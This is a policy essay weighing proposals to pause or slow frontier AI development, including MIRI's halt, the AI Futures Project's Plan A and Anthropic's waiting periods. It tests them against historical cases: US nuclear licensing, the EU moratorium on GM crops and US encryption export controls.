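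Belrose opposes a global halt even if it would work. In the comments on her essay she put the chance that it would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent, because she expected enforcement to need something close to a world government. She put the risk from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent, so on her estimates a halt would add far more risk than it removed. MIRI replies that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, since whoever controlled the first aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. The draft relies on powers that governments already use elsewhere, such as export controls and nuclear inspections. Both sides are guessing at these probabilities, and they disagree mostly about how likely misaligned AI is to destroy humanity.

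MIRI says that the political will for its agreement does not exist, and proposes building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. In the meantime, a review that holds back one dangerous model could still be worth having, even if it could never replace the agreement.

### A pause first, then a negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project takes a position between pacing and a halt that might last decades. It supports waiting periods as a helpful first step but wants them to be longer than Amodei proposes. It favours an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

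The scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's preferred outcome. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without government action, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, so the ten-year delay is a target rather than an estimate of what any procedure would achieve.

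Each country would start by declaring its computing infrastructure. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world would then pause new training while governments negotiated, and resume under a rule of "total research transparency". Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that companies would publish everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the companies' work. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, so no single company would have a secret lead to protect.

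Publishing research would normally help rivals go faster, so the plan depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes sites where American auditors could watch at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, with Chinese auditors doing the same in the United States. A country with a million advanced chips could still hide up to 15,000, and MIRI estimates that frontier development needs thousands. A longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed, which helps explain why the plan does not keep the world paused until 2040.

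Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project know that governments may not listen, but they think it is still worth recommending what would work. Their plan and MIRI's both begin with a stop and depend on inspectors. MIRI would keep frontier development halted until alignment research had been shown to work, whereas the AI Futures Project would resume it after the negotiations and use slow, public progress to learn how to make stronger models safe.

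### Five questions on which the sides part

Much of this argument turns on claims that people can check, at least roughly, against the history of other technologies.

1. **How much time does procedure add?** Häggström expects days or months when the world needs years. If licensing has delayed other technologies by decades, his objection applies to Anthropic's short waiting period and not to procedure in general.

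2. **Does the work move elsewhere?** Belrose, Decker and MIRI all expect it to. Belrose and Decker take this as a reason not to pause, and MIRI takes it as a reason to bind every country. If work tends to stay where it is, or if other countries copy the procedure, domestic rules can achieve more than any of them allow.

3. **Does paused research recover, and does anyone use the time?** If investment and talent return after a pause, the fear of an AI winter loses much of its force. But recovery is no benefit to safety if scientists and officials did nothing useful while they waited.

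4. **Does a ban do better than a procedure?** MIRI thinks only a prohibition can hold back superintelligence for long enough. A ban may also be harder to pass, easier to evade or harder to lift, and cases in which some places banned a technology while others merely delayed it can help to show which.

5. **What does delay cost?** Supporters of speed count the patients who die waiting for a cure, and supporters of delay count the disasters that never happen. The patients are usually easier to count, so a comparison based only on measured losses will tend to favour speed.

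## How much time can procedure add? US nuclear power

US nuclear power is the standard example of a technology that licensing slowed for decades. Reactors that utilities began building in the mid-1970s did take about twice as long to finish as those begun less than ten years earlier, and they cost almost four times as much per kilowatt of capacity. The costs in this table are inflation-adjusted averages from a US Energy Department survey of 75 plants. The building times are approximate.

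| Construction began | Typical building time | Cost per kilowatt (1966–67 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 5 to 6 years | 1.0 |
| 1970–71 | about 8 years | 2.3 |
| 1974–75 | 11 to 12 years | 3.8 |

These are "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. The owners did not foresee the increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites an average overrun of 241 percent for plants begun after 1970. At that rate, a plant forecast to cost $1 billion would end up costing $3.4 billion.

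Licensing became stricter during the same years, but the timing alone does not show that it was to blame.

### Two licences and a halt

A US utility needed a permit to build a reactor and then, years later, a separate licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could grant the permit based on a preliminary design. It checked the final design before granting the operating licence, and by then the utility had spent most of the money. Opponents could contest either step at a hearing.

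From 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC did little to comply. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and put off any environmental review in licensing cases until March 1971. Applications had already "all but overwhelmed" its staff, and it feared a "quantum leap" in the time each one took, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

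Environmentalists sued over Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to assess the full environmental impact of each plant itself and compare it with the alternatives. The ruling covered many plants that the AEC had already approved. The magazine Resources reported that the court suggested the AEC consider "a temporary halt in construction" during the reviews.

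At the start of 1972, 65 applications covering 97 reactors were waiting. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, blames the ruling for a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions that ended in May 1972, but the ruling can explain at most the last ten months. A halt of that length must have begun around the end of 1970, more than six months before the court ruled. The AEC's overloaded staff and a dispute about reactor safety may explain some of the earlier delay.

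The permanent delay was shorter than the two years that engineering firms and the AEC had expected environmental work to add to every project. The AEC soon cut the average review for a construction permit to less than ten months. By 1974 it took 19 months from accepting an application to issuing the permit, according to the American Nuclear Society's article *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

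### New rules for half-built plants

Safety rules kept changing after construction began. In the late 1960s the AEC's advisers realised that molten fuel from the new larger reactors might break through the containment building, the airtight shell that keeps radioactive material in. Preventing a disaster would then depend on the emergency cooling system. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers drained a nine-inch model reactor core through a break and injected emergency water. About 90 percent of that water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, but nobody had predicted the result.

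The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, partly to avoid holding up licences, and in June 1971 it issued interim rules that would force some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests got out anyway. Critics called for a moratorium on licensing, and the AEC held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half. The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim one. According to the NRC's history, the affair damaged trust in the AEC, and opponents contested a growing number of licences in these years. Trying to keep the tests quiet probably delayed licensing more than disclosing them would have.

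The threat of delay could also change what utilities built. Utilities resisted installing cooling towers, which keep a plant's hot waste water from harming fish, until they found that lawsuits and postponements cost more than the towers. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways included cooling equipment.

A new rule costs far more to apply to a half-built plant than to one still being designed. Workers may have to tear out finished pipework while engineers redo their calculations and other crews wait. In 1988 the Energy Department's cost database listed "constantly changing designs in response to new requirements" among the causes of rising costs. Disputes between federal agencies could also cause delays. One such dispute stopped construction at Seabrook in New Hampshire for more than half a year after the plant had received its permit, according to a 1978 article on the Cato Institute's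 website.

### Three Mile Island and Shoreham

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost its cooling water. The emergency system started correctly, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

The NRC did not issue another full-power operating licence until August 1980, 17 months after the accident. It required changes to control rooms, instruments and operator training, and it made emergency planning for the surrounding area a condition of operation. Delays and costs rose sharply at the plants then under construction, about a third of the US fleet, according to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power.

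The emergency-planning rule kept Shoreham, a plant on Long Island, from going into full operation. The Long Island Lighting Company had announced the project in the 1960s at a price below $100 million. Construction began in 1973 and was essentially complete by 1984. But in 1983 Suffolk County had concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and it refused to take part in an emergency plan. New York's governor supported the county, and the reactor never got beyond low-power tests.

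The NRC eventually changed its rules to let a utility submit its own plan, and it granted Shoreham a full licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the state could dismantle it. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

A county with no authority over reactor safety stopped Shoreham by declining to cooperate with required evacuation planning. The NRC never refused the plant a licence. The evacuation dispute decided the outcome but did not cause all of the delay, because Shoreham also had engineering problems, including a cracked crankshaft in an emergency generator. Seabrook was licensed despite a similar dispute, but the finished reactor stood idle for more than three years before it received its full licence in 1990.

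### How much of the cost came from regulation?

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to trace where the extra money went. They took a Westinghouse reactor whose basic design stayed the same from 1976 to 1987 and split the plant's cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine and on-site supervision. They then divided the increase in each account by the total increase. If a plant's cost rose by $500 million and $100 million of that was for supervision, supervision would have contributed 20 percent of the increase.

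Indirect costs, which cover support for construction such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings rather than the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself, contributed 72 percent of the increase. Engineering hours go up when the NRC changes a rule, but also when a manager schedules two crews to work in the same room. The accounts record both as engineering or supervision, so the figure does not show that regulation caused 72 percent of the increase.

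To get closer to the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building from 1976 to 2017, based on the amount of steel and concrete, the price of each and the hours workers needed to install them. They then used engineering knowledge, patents and journal articles to judge what had caused each change.

They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, and another 30 percent to research and development, including redesigns. Most of the rest came from worsening performance that did not result directly from regulatory requirements, such as low morale and poor supply of materials.

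The 30 percent figure for the containment building can't be applied to whole plants. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and 80 percent of its increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse introduced a design with a much thicker steel shell. The figure could also be too low even for the building, because some redesigns were meant to improve safety and constant inspections may have hurt morale.

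Work on site became much slower. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete installed per hour of labour fell by half and the amount of steel by 40 percent, while productivity in construction as a whole fell by only about 14 percent. The sharpest drop at nuclear sites came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the NRC's response was partly responsible. But interviews with workers also pointed to bad management. Workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews.

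### Demand, interest and management

The market for reactors collapsed before Three Mile Island. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered from 1974 onwards. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but after the oil crisis of 1973 it grew at less than half that rate, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. Some slowed construction to spread out the spending, which lengthened building times without any action by a regulator.

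High interest rates made slow construction very expensive. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion evenly over the building period and pays 10 percent interest. If the plant takes six years to build, the utility owes about $1.35 billion when it opens. If it takes twelve, the utility owes about $1.87 billion, although the plant's cost before interest is the same. In the early 1980s US banks charged even their best customers as much as 20 percent, which made delays much more expensive, whatever their cause.

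Some owners also took on more than they could manage. The Washington Public Power Supply System began five reactors in the 1970s, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Florida Power & Light built its St. Lucie 2 reactor in about six years, from 1977 to 1983, while the NRC was issuing its new rules after Three Mile Island. The company had already built a similar reactor on the same site. St. Lucie 2 is only one plant, but it shows that a project did not have to take twelve years under the rules of the time.

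More recent projects also suggest that delays have causes other than licensing. In 2012, the NRC gave the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia permission to build and operate in a single step, a procedure it had created to avoid another Shoreham. The reactors still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

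### Why other countries paid less

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many of the other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. They concluded from these differences that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

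Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that overnight costs leave out interest. They also accused Lovering and colleagues of selecting data, for instance by ignoring problems with the French figures. Interest is one of the main costs of delay, so a comparison of overnight costs misses much of the expense that a slow procedure can add.

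Even if the international comparison is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. France had a national utility that ordered standard reactors in long series, while the United States had dozens of utilities, several competing manufacturers and many one-off designs. According to Davis, the manufacturer Combustion Engineering strongly opposed freezing its designs because it believed it could out-engineer Westinghouse. No country has both French regulations and American-style utilities, a combination that would allow a better test.

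### One to four years for each reactor

Reactors begun in 1974–75 took about six years longer to build than those begun in 1966–67. No study has measured how much of that extra time came from procedure, but the evidence allows a rough range.

A low estimate of the time procedure added comes from comparing nuclear plants with coal and oil plants, which faced the same inflation, labour shortages and late deliveries but not nuclear licensing. In 1973 the AEC estimated that a nuclear plant took 7.5 years to build and a comparable coal or oil plant about six. Part of that 1.5-year difference came from the greater complexity of a reactor, so procedure added perhaps one year. This estimate is cautious because the AEC's figures predate Three Mile Island.

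If regulation caused all the indirect costs in the study by Eash-Gates and colleagues, and lengthened construction in the same proportion as it raised costs, procedure would explain 72 percent of the six extra years, or a little over four years. This upper estimate is probably too high, because indirect costs include the results of bad management.

Procedure therefore probably delayed a typical US reactor begun in the mid-1970s by one to four years. Even one year is more than four times the 84 days that Häggström calculated for Anthropic's waiting periods.

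Procedure was not the only cause of the gap in US reactor building, which lasted far longer than four years. No utility applied to build a new reactor between the late 1970s and 2007, so for most of the gap the NRC had no applications to delay. Fear of another Shoreham surely discouraged some utilities, but slow growth in demand and, later, cheap natural gas would have discouraged many of them anyway.

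### Other countries kept building

A power plant has to be near its customers, so when a US utility cancelled a reactor, it wasn't built in another country instead. The utility usually burned coal, which killed people through air pollution. France, Japan and South Korea built reactors to meet their own demand, and China later did the same. France alone connected 58 large reactors to its grid between 1977 and 1999. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* reports that costs stayed fairly stable in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India, and that China and South Korea kept costs down by building proven designs many times over.

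A US delay does little to postpone the first use of a reactor design that another country is willing to build, because designs can move abroad much more easily than power plants. Westinghouse developed the AP1000, the reactor at Vogtle, but the first one began operating in China in 2018, five years before Vogtle's. The BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, received its first US construction permit in September 2026. By then a Canadian utility was already building one in Ontario, as reported in World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

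Reactor design has developed slowly worldwide. Most new reactors still use ordinary water for cooling, as the first commercial US plants did. This is also true in France and China, which built reactors quickly, so US licensing can't be the main reason. The case for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, weakened when uranium turned out to be plentiful. The AEC had treated the breeder as a national priority and moved money to it from research on the safety of existing designs. Congress ended the main US breeder project in 1983 amid worries about its cost and the spread of nuclear weapons.

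US procedure is more likely to have helped delay high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. The United States permitted two in the 1960s and no more until November 2026, while China has had one in commercial operation since 2023. But weak demand for new reactors of any kind may explain the gap just as well as licensing does.

### What happened when the government sped up licensing

The United States has recently begun to loosen its regulation of nuclear power. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025) went further. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any application to build and operate a reactor. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order capped those fees to discourage it from missing the deadline.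 The order also told the NRC to restrict the design changes it could demand after construction had begun. Such changes had caused a lot of rework in the 1970s.

The NRC had until late November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. In October it completed a rule on contested hearings, which had often taken years. Most hearings should now take about a year and run alongside the staff's technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November it announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate on new designs and important safety questions (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Larger changes took longer. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July, and the NRC was still proposing broad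 changes to its licensing and oversight rules in September.

Permits did arrive quickly. The NRC approved the Tennessee Valley Authority's BWRX-300 after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule. In November it approved four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas after 18 months. That was its third construction permit for an advanced reactor in 2026, according to the NRC (2026).

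Construction did not start immediately at either site. The Tennessee Valley Authority had not set a starting date and was still negotiating over who would share the costs. Dow had not decided whether to build. It expected to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and, if it went ahead, to open the plant in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Both projects still need an operating licence, the second step that stopped Shoreham.

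These reviews were only slightly faster than the AEC's 19 months in 1974, and quick permits did not save the industry when the market for new reactors collapsed soon afterward. Financing now seems to determine when the two new projects will open, so receiving their permits a few months later might not have delayed them. It is still too early to call the reforms a failure, because a reliable deadline could persuade other companies to apply, and that effect would take years to appear.

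### How to separate procedure from economics

Construction records from individual plants would be the best evidence. A useful record would show when and why each stoppage happened, and whether the stopped work was on the critical path. Researchers could then add up the months that the NRC's decisions added to construction and compare them with the months added by financing, suppliers and bad planning.

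Researchers could also compare nuclear and coal plants that the same utility built in the same years, since both had the same managers, interest rates and customers. If the nuclear plants fell much further behind schedule after a new NRC rule while the coal plants stayed on schedule, the rule would be the likely cause. The comparison would need to allow for the new pollution rules that coal plants faced in the 1970s.

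The current reforms offer another test of how much procedure matters, if the NRC keeps to its deadlines and stops changing requirements during construction. If companies with permits then start building and finish in five or six years, the old procedures probably mattered a great deal. If they don't build, or the new reactors run as late as Vogtle's did, the main obstacles were probably money and management.

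## Does the work move elsewhere? European biotechnology, encryption and satellites

Reactors have to be built near their customers, but seeds, software and satellites can be made almost anywhere. If procedural delays at home mainly shift work to foreign competitors, as Belrose, Decker and MIRI all expect, the history of these products should show it.

Work can move abroad when a company relocates its laboratories, or when it stays where it is and loses customers to a foreign rival. Relocation is easy to see, but a lost customer is weaker evidence that the delay moved the work, because the rival might have won the business anyway. If the rival was already selling the product when the delay began, the delay can't have postponed the technology's arrival in the world, even if it hurt the company that had to wait.

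### Insulin in Frankfurt

In 1984 the German company Hoechst applied to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria at its main site in Frankfurt. The plant did not begin regular production until 1998.

The Green Party, which opposed genetic engineering, joined the state government in 1985 and took over its environment ministry. Neighbours of the plant also sued. In November 1989 a court in Kassel ruled that nobody could operate such a plant until parliament had passed a law expressly allowing genetic engineering. Parliament passed one the following year. It is unclear how much of the remaining eight years went on permits and how much on Hoechst's own decisions.

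While Hoechst waited for permission to make insulin with bacteria, Germans with diabetes could use imported insulin of the same kind. The American company Eli Lilly had been selling it since 1982, two years before Hoechst applied. Production in Germany was delayed by up to 14 years, but there was no net delay to the technology.

Hoechst reached the market 16 years after Lilly, but the work came back. Sanofi, the French company that now owns the site, still makes insulin there, in one of the world's largest insulin plants.

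### Five and a half years without a new crop

The EU's pause in approving genetically modified (GM) crops affected a whole industry. The EU approved a GM product in October 1998 and did not approve another until May 2004, when it allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

No law ordered the stop. A company that wanted to sell a GM product applied to one member state, which assessed the product. If another member state objected, the application went to the European Commission, which consulted a scientific committee and then put a draft decision to representatives of all the member states. If they could not agree, ministers had three months to decide, after which the Commission could approve the product itself. The member state that had received the application still had to consent in writing. The procedure as a whole had no time limit (Wüger 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*).

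Applications stalled at every stage. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would take steps to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Governments repeatedly asked applicants for more information. When a revised law took effect in October 2002, companies had to update their applications and officials had to assess them again. Some products passed every earlier stage, but the national authority never gave its consent.

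The labelling and tracing rules arrived in late 2003 and approvals resumed the next spring, but most of the five governments still opposed them. Denmark, France, Greece and Luxembourg voted against the sweetcorn even though the rules they had asked for were now in place. Ministers reached no majority either way, so the Commission approved it without them. The five had held up approvals for years without winning a vote because the procedure had many steps and no deadline, which gave each government several chances to delay an approval by not acting.

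### What "undue delay" means in trade law

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to set up a panel to rule on the EU's de facto moratorium on GM products. US industry groups later estimated that the moratorium had cost about $300 million a year in lost exports since 1998, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*.

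A WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". Howse and Horn write in *European Communities* that no earlier WTO case had defined the phrase. The EU argued that approvals had slowed but never stopped, and that every delay had a good reason, such as a need for more information or a second look at new science. It also pointed to the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in modified organisms that sets a general period of 270 days for a decision but lets a government extend it by requesting more information. The WTO panel declined to take the treaty into account because it did not bind all the countries concerned.

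The panel reported in September 2006. It read "undue" as unjustified, so the reason for a delay matters more than its length. A regulator can lawfully take several years over a review if it is waiting for a study it needs, but holding an application without working on it can be unlawful after a much shorter time. The panel did not accept the wish for better legislation as sufficient reason to delay applications under the existing law. It found undue delay in the general stop and in the handling of 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which brought the American case.

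The three exporters had also argued that the stop was itself a health measure, which would have obliged the EU to show scientific evidence of risk. The panel disagreed and called it a procedural decision to delay final decisions, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. Six member states had also banned particular GM products that the EU had already approved. The panel did treat those bans as health measures, and found that none rested on a proper risk assessment. A government can therefore delay a product without the scientific evidence it would need to ban it, but it still has to justify the time it takes.

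The ruling had little practical effect on the EU's stop on approvals. The panel made no recommendation about the stop because the EU had begun approving products again, and the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stresses that some moratoria might still be justifiable. By December 2010 the EU counted 34 GM products authorised since the dispute began, nearly all for import and not for planting. The United States replied that none had been approved since August, according to the WTO's *EC — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2010). The case took more than three years to decide, so a government that wants to delay a technology for a few years has little to fear from the WTO.

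### Fields in the Americas, imports in Europe

While the EU approved no GM crops, farmers elsewhere almost tripled the area they planted with them. The figures below are rounded, industry-backed estimates in millions of hectares.

| Year | World | United States | Argentina and Brazil | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 28 | 21 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 2004 | 81 | 48 | 21 | 0.06 |
| 2019 | 190 | 72 | 77 | 0.11 |

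By 2019 the Americas grew almost 90 percent of the world's GM crops. The EU grew less than 0.1 percent, nearly all of it a single insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal that the EU had approved in 1998, before it stopped approving new ones. But the EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of GM soya from the Americas to feed its livestock, so some of the GM farming there serves European customers.

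The stop can't explain most of this gap. The United States already had about three quarters of the world's GM area when the stop began. Most GM crops are soya, maize, cotton or oilseed rape, and European farmers grow little soya or cotton. European shoppers were also hostile to GM food. In 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease could probably kill people. By 1999 the big British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food, so even a seed company with a quick approval would have had trouble finding buyers.

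Research is a better place to look for an effect. Applications for field trials of GM crops in the EU fell by about three quarters between 1998 and the early 2000s. Trials are expensive and pay off only if the crop can later be sold, so companies had good reason to run them where they expected to sell seed.

American farmers had been planting GM soya and maize since 1996, so Europe's stop did not delay the first use of those crops, but it may have delayed later crops. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that the stop had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in GM products and impede research. The United States was arguing its own case, but the fear of losing European customers did influence farmers well outside Europe. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat that was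 close to approval, after North American farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan might refuse their grain. In 2020 Argentina became the first country to approve a GM wheat for growing, but it allowed planting only if Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import the wheat. Restrictions in rich countries may also have made governments in Asia and Africa more cautious about crops meant for their own poor, such as Golden Rice.

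For wheat, then, Europe's reluctance probably did contribute to a net delay of some years. In the formula for net delay, s was above zero, though for a different reason than in Gan's model of AI. The followers slowed down because they wanted to sell to the country that was delaying, not because they had less to copy.

### BASF leaves for North Carolina

The German chemical company BASF is the clearest example of a firm that moved its work elsewhere. Its Amflora potato contained only one of the two usual kinds of starch, which made it useful for making paper and glue. BASF's developers applied in 1996 for permission to grow it. The European Commission approved it in March 2010, making it the first GM crop that the Commission had allowed European farmers to plant since 1998.

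In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and stop developing GM crops meant only for Europe. It blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. BASF already had approval for its GM potato, Amflora, but farmers had planted very little of it. In 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not shown national representatives the latest scientific opinion before deciding.

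BASF left after its 14-year review was over, so the review was not the only obstacle. The long review and the weak market probably had a common cause, since ministers who stalled applications were often responding to the same voters who did not want to eat the crops. The delay also gave competitors time to develop alternatives. The Dutch starch producer Avebe brought out a potato with similar starch that it had bred without genetic modification. This is also displacement, although the work moved to another method and stayed in Europe.

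### Gene editing gets its own delay

Newer methods can change a plant's existing genes without adding any from another species. The best known, CRISPR, dates from 2012. Breeders hoped that EU law would treat edited plants like ordinary ones, but in July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they fell under the rules for GM organisms.

Under those rules, studies for one product often cost several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinational companies can afford, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024). Other countries chose lighter procedures. About ten edited varieties have won approval for sale in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines, including a Japanese tomato meant to help with blood pressure and a Chinese wheat that resists mildew. An American company was selling oil from an edited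 soybean in 2019, a year after the European ruling.

The EU has slowly changed its position. The Commission proposed new rules for edited plants in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the rules divide these plants into two categories. Plants in the first category have only a limited number of changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law will treat them like conventional plants. Plants with more complex changes fall into the second category and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make their own insecticide can't enter the first category, however small the edit.

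The rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. By then, European breeders will have waited ten years from the court's ruling. Until that date every edited plant remains subject to the GM rules, and the Commission still has to write the detailed requirements for showing that a plant belongs in the first category. The new law offers no similar route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

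Again the net delay to the technology looks close to zero, because the United States and Japan went ahead. Researchers in more than 35 countries are working on edited crops. Crops that matter mostly to European farmers may be an exception, since breeders elsewhere have little reason to edit them.

### Forty bits

The European rules governed what companies could grow or sell in Europe, whereas American export licences restricted what American companies could sell abroad.

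Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key is a secret number, and its length is measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a modest increase in length makes guessing very much harder. Suppose an eavesdropper can try a billion keys a second:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
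| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

The US government regulated encryption exports as munitions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want strong encryption to spread abroad. From 1992 a company could get quick permission to export mass-market software if its keys had no more than 40 bits. Software with longer keys needed a slower review, which it often failed. Netscape therefore made two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days using spare time on his institute's computers.

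The government loosened the rules in steps. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to build in key recovery for the authorities. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. For web browsers, the local delay was about five years, counted from Netscape's first release.

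### The 805 foreign products

Foreign companies developed more encryption products while American companies needed permission from Washington to export theirs. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 encryption products made outside the United States, from 35 countries. A similar survey eighteen months earlier had found 656 from 29 countries. The United Kingdom had the most, followed by Germany. On average the foreign products were as good as American ones, and some foreign companies advertised that buying American meant red tape and weak security.

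Licensing can move more business abroad than sales of the licensed product, as the German company Brokat shows. German banks could not get strong encryption in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft, so Brokat sold it to them. Within a few years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, but it won Brokat the banks as customers, and the company then sold them its other products. The advantage did not last, and Brokat became insolvent in 2001 when the internet boom ended.

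Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. That is no reason to doubt the count, but a count of products can mislead because a program with fifty users counts as much as Microsoft's browser. Only 167 of the 805 products certainly used strong methods. The Commerce Department and the NSA had reported in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets, but also that customers could not judge the strength of encryption and sometimes chose a foreign product because of its label.

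The survey can't show how many of the foreign products existed because of the controls, but later history suggests that many would have appeared anyway. In 1997, about 41 percent of the known products came from outside the United States. In 2016, after 16 years of much looser rules, cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* counted 865 products, of which 546, or 63 percent, were foreign. The two surveys used different methods, so the exact change means little. But if American licences had been the main reason for making encryption abroad, the foreign share should have fallen once the rules were relaxed.

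Encryption is also hard to contain because it is mathematics. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so in 1997 supporters of PGP, an American program for encrypting email, legally shipped its source code abroad in print. Volunteers in Norway scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

### Strong encryption still spread late

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the export controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users still got it. The controls also slowed its use inside the United States, where it was always legal, because a company that had to leave strong encryption out of its export version had less reason to build it into its main product.

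Most people use whatever protection comes with their software, and in the 1990s most of that software was American. A criminal or a foreign spy could install a Swiss program instead, but an ordinary office in Madrid used the browser it already had, with its 40-bit keys. The licences therefore delayed strong encryption mostly for people who posed no threat and hardly affected those the NSA most wanted to monitor.

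The length of the delay is uncertain. Encrypted connections did not make up half of web page loads until about 2017, long after the controls had ended. Adoption was also slow because websites had to buy certificates and run faster computers, and because few users complained about the lack of encryption. Export licences can therefore explain only part of the wait, perhaps a few years at the beginning.

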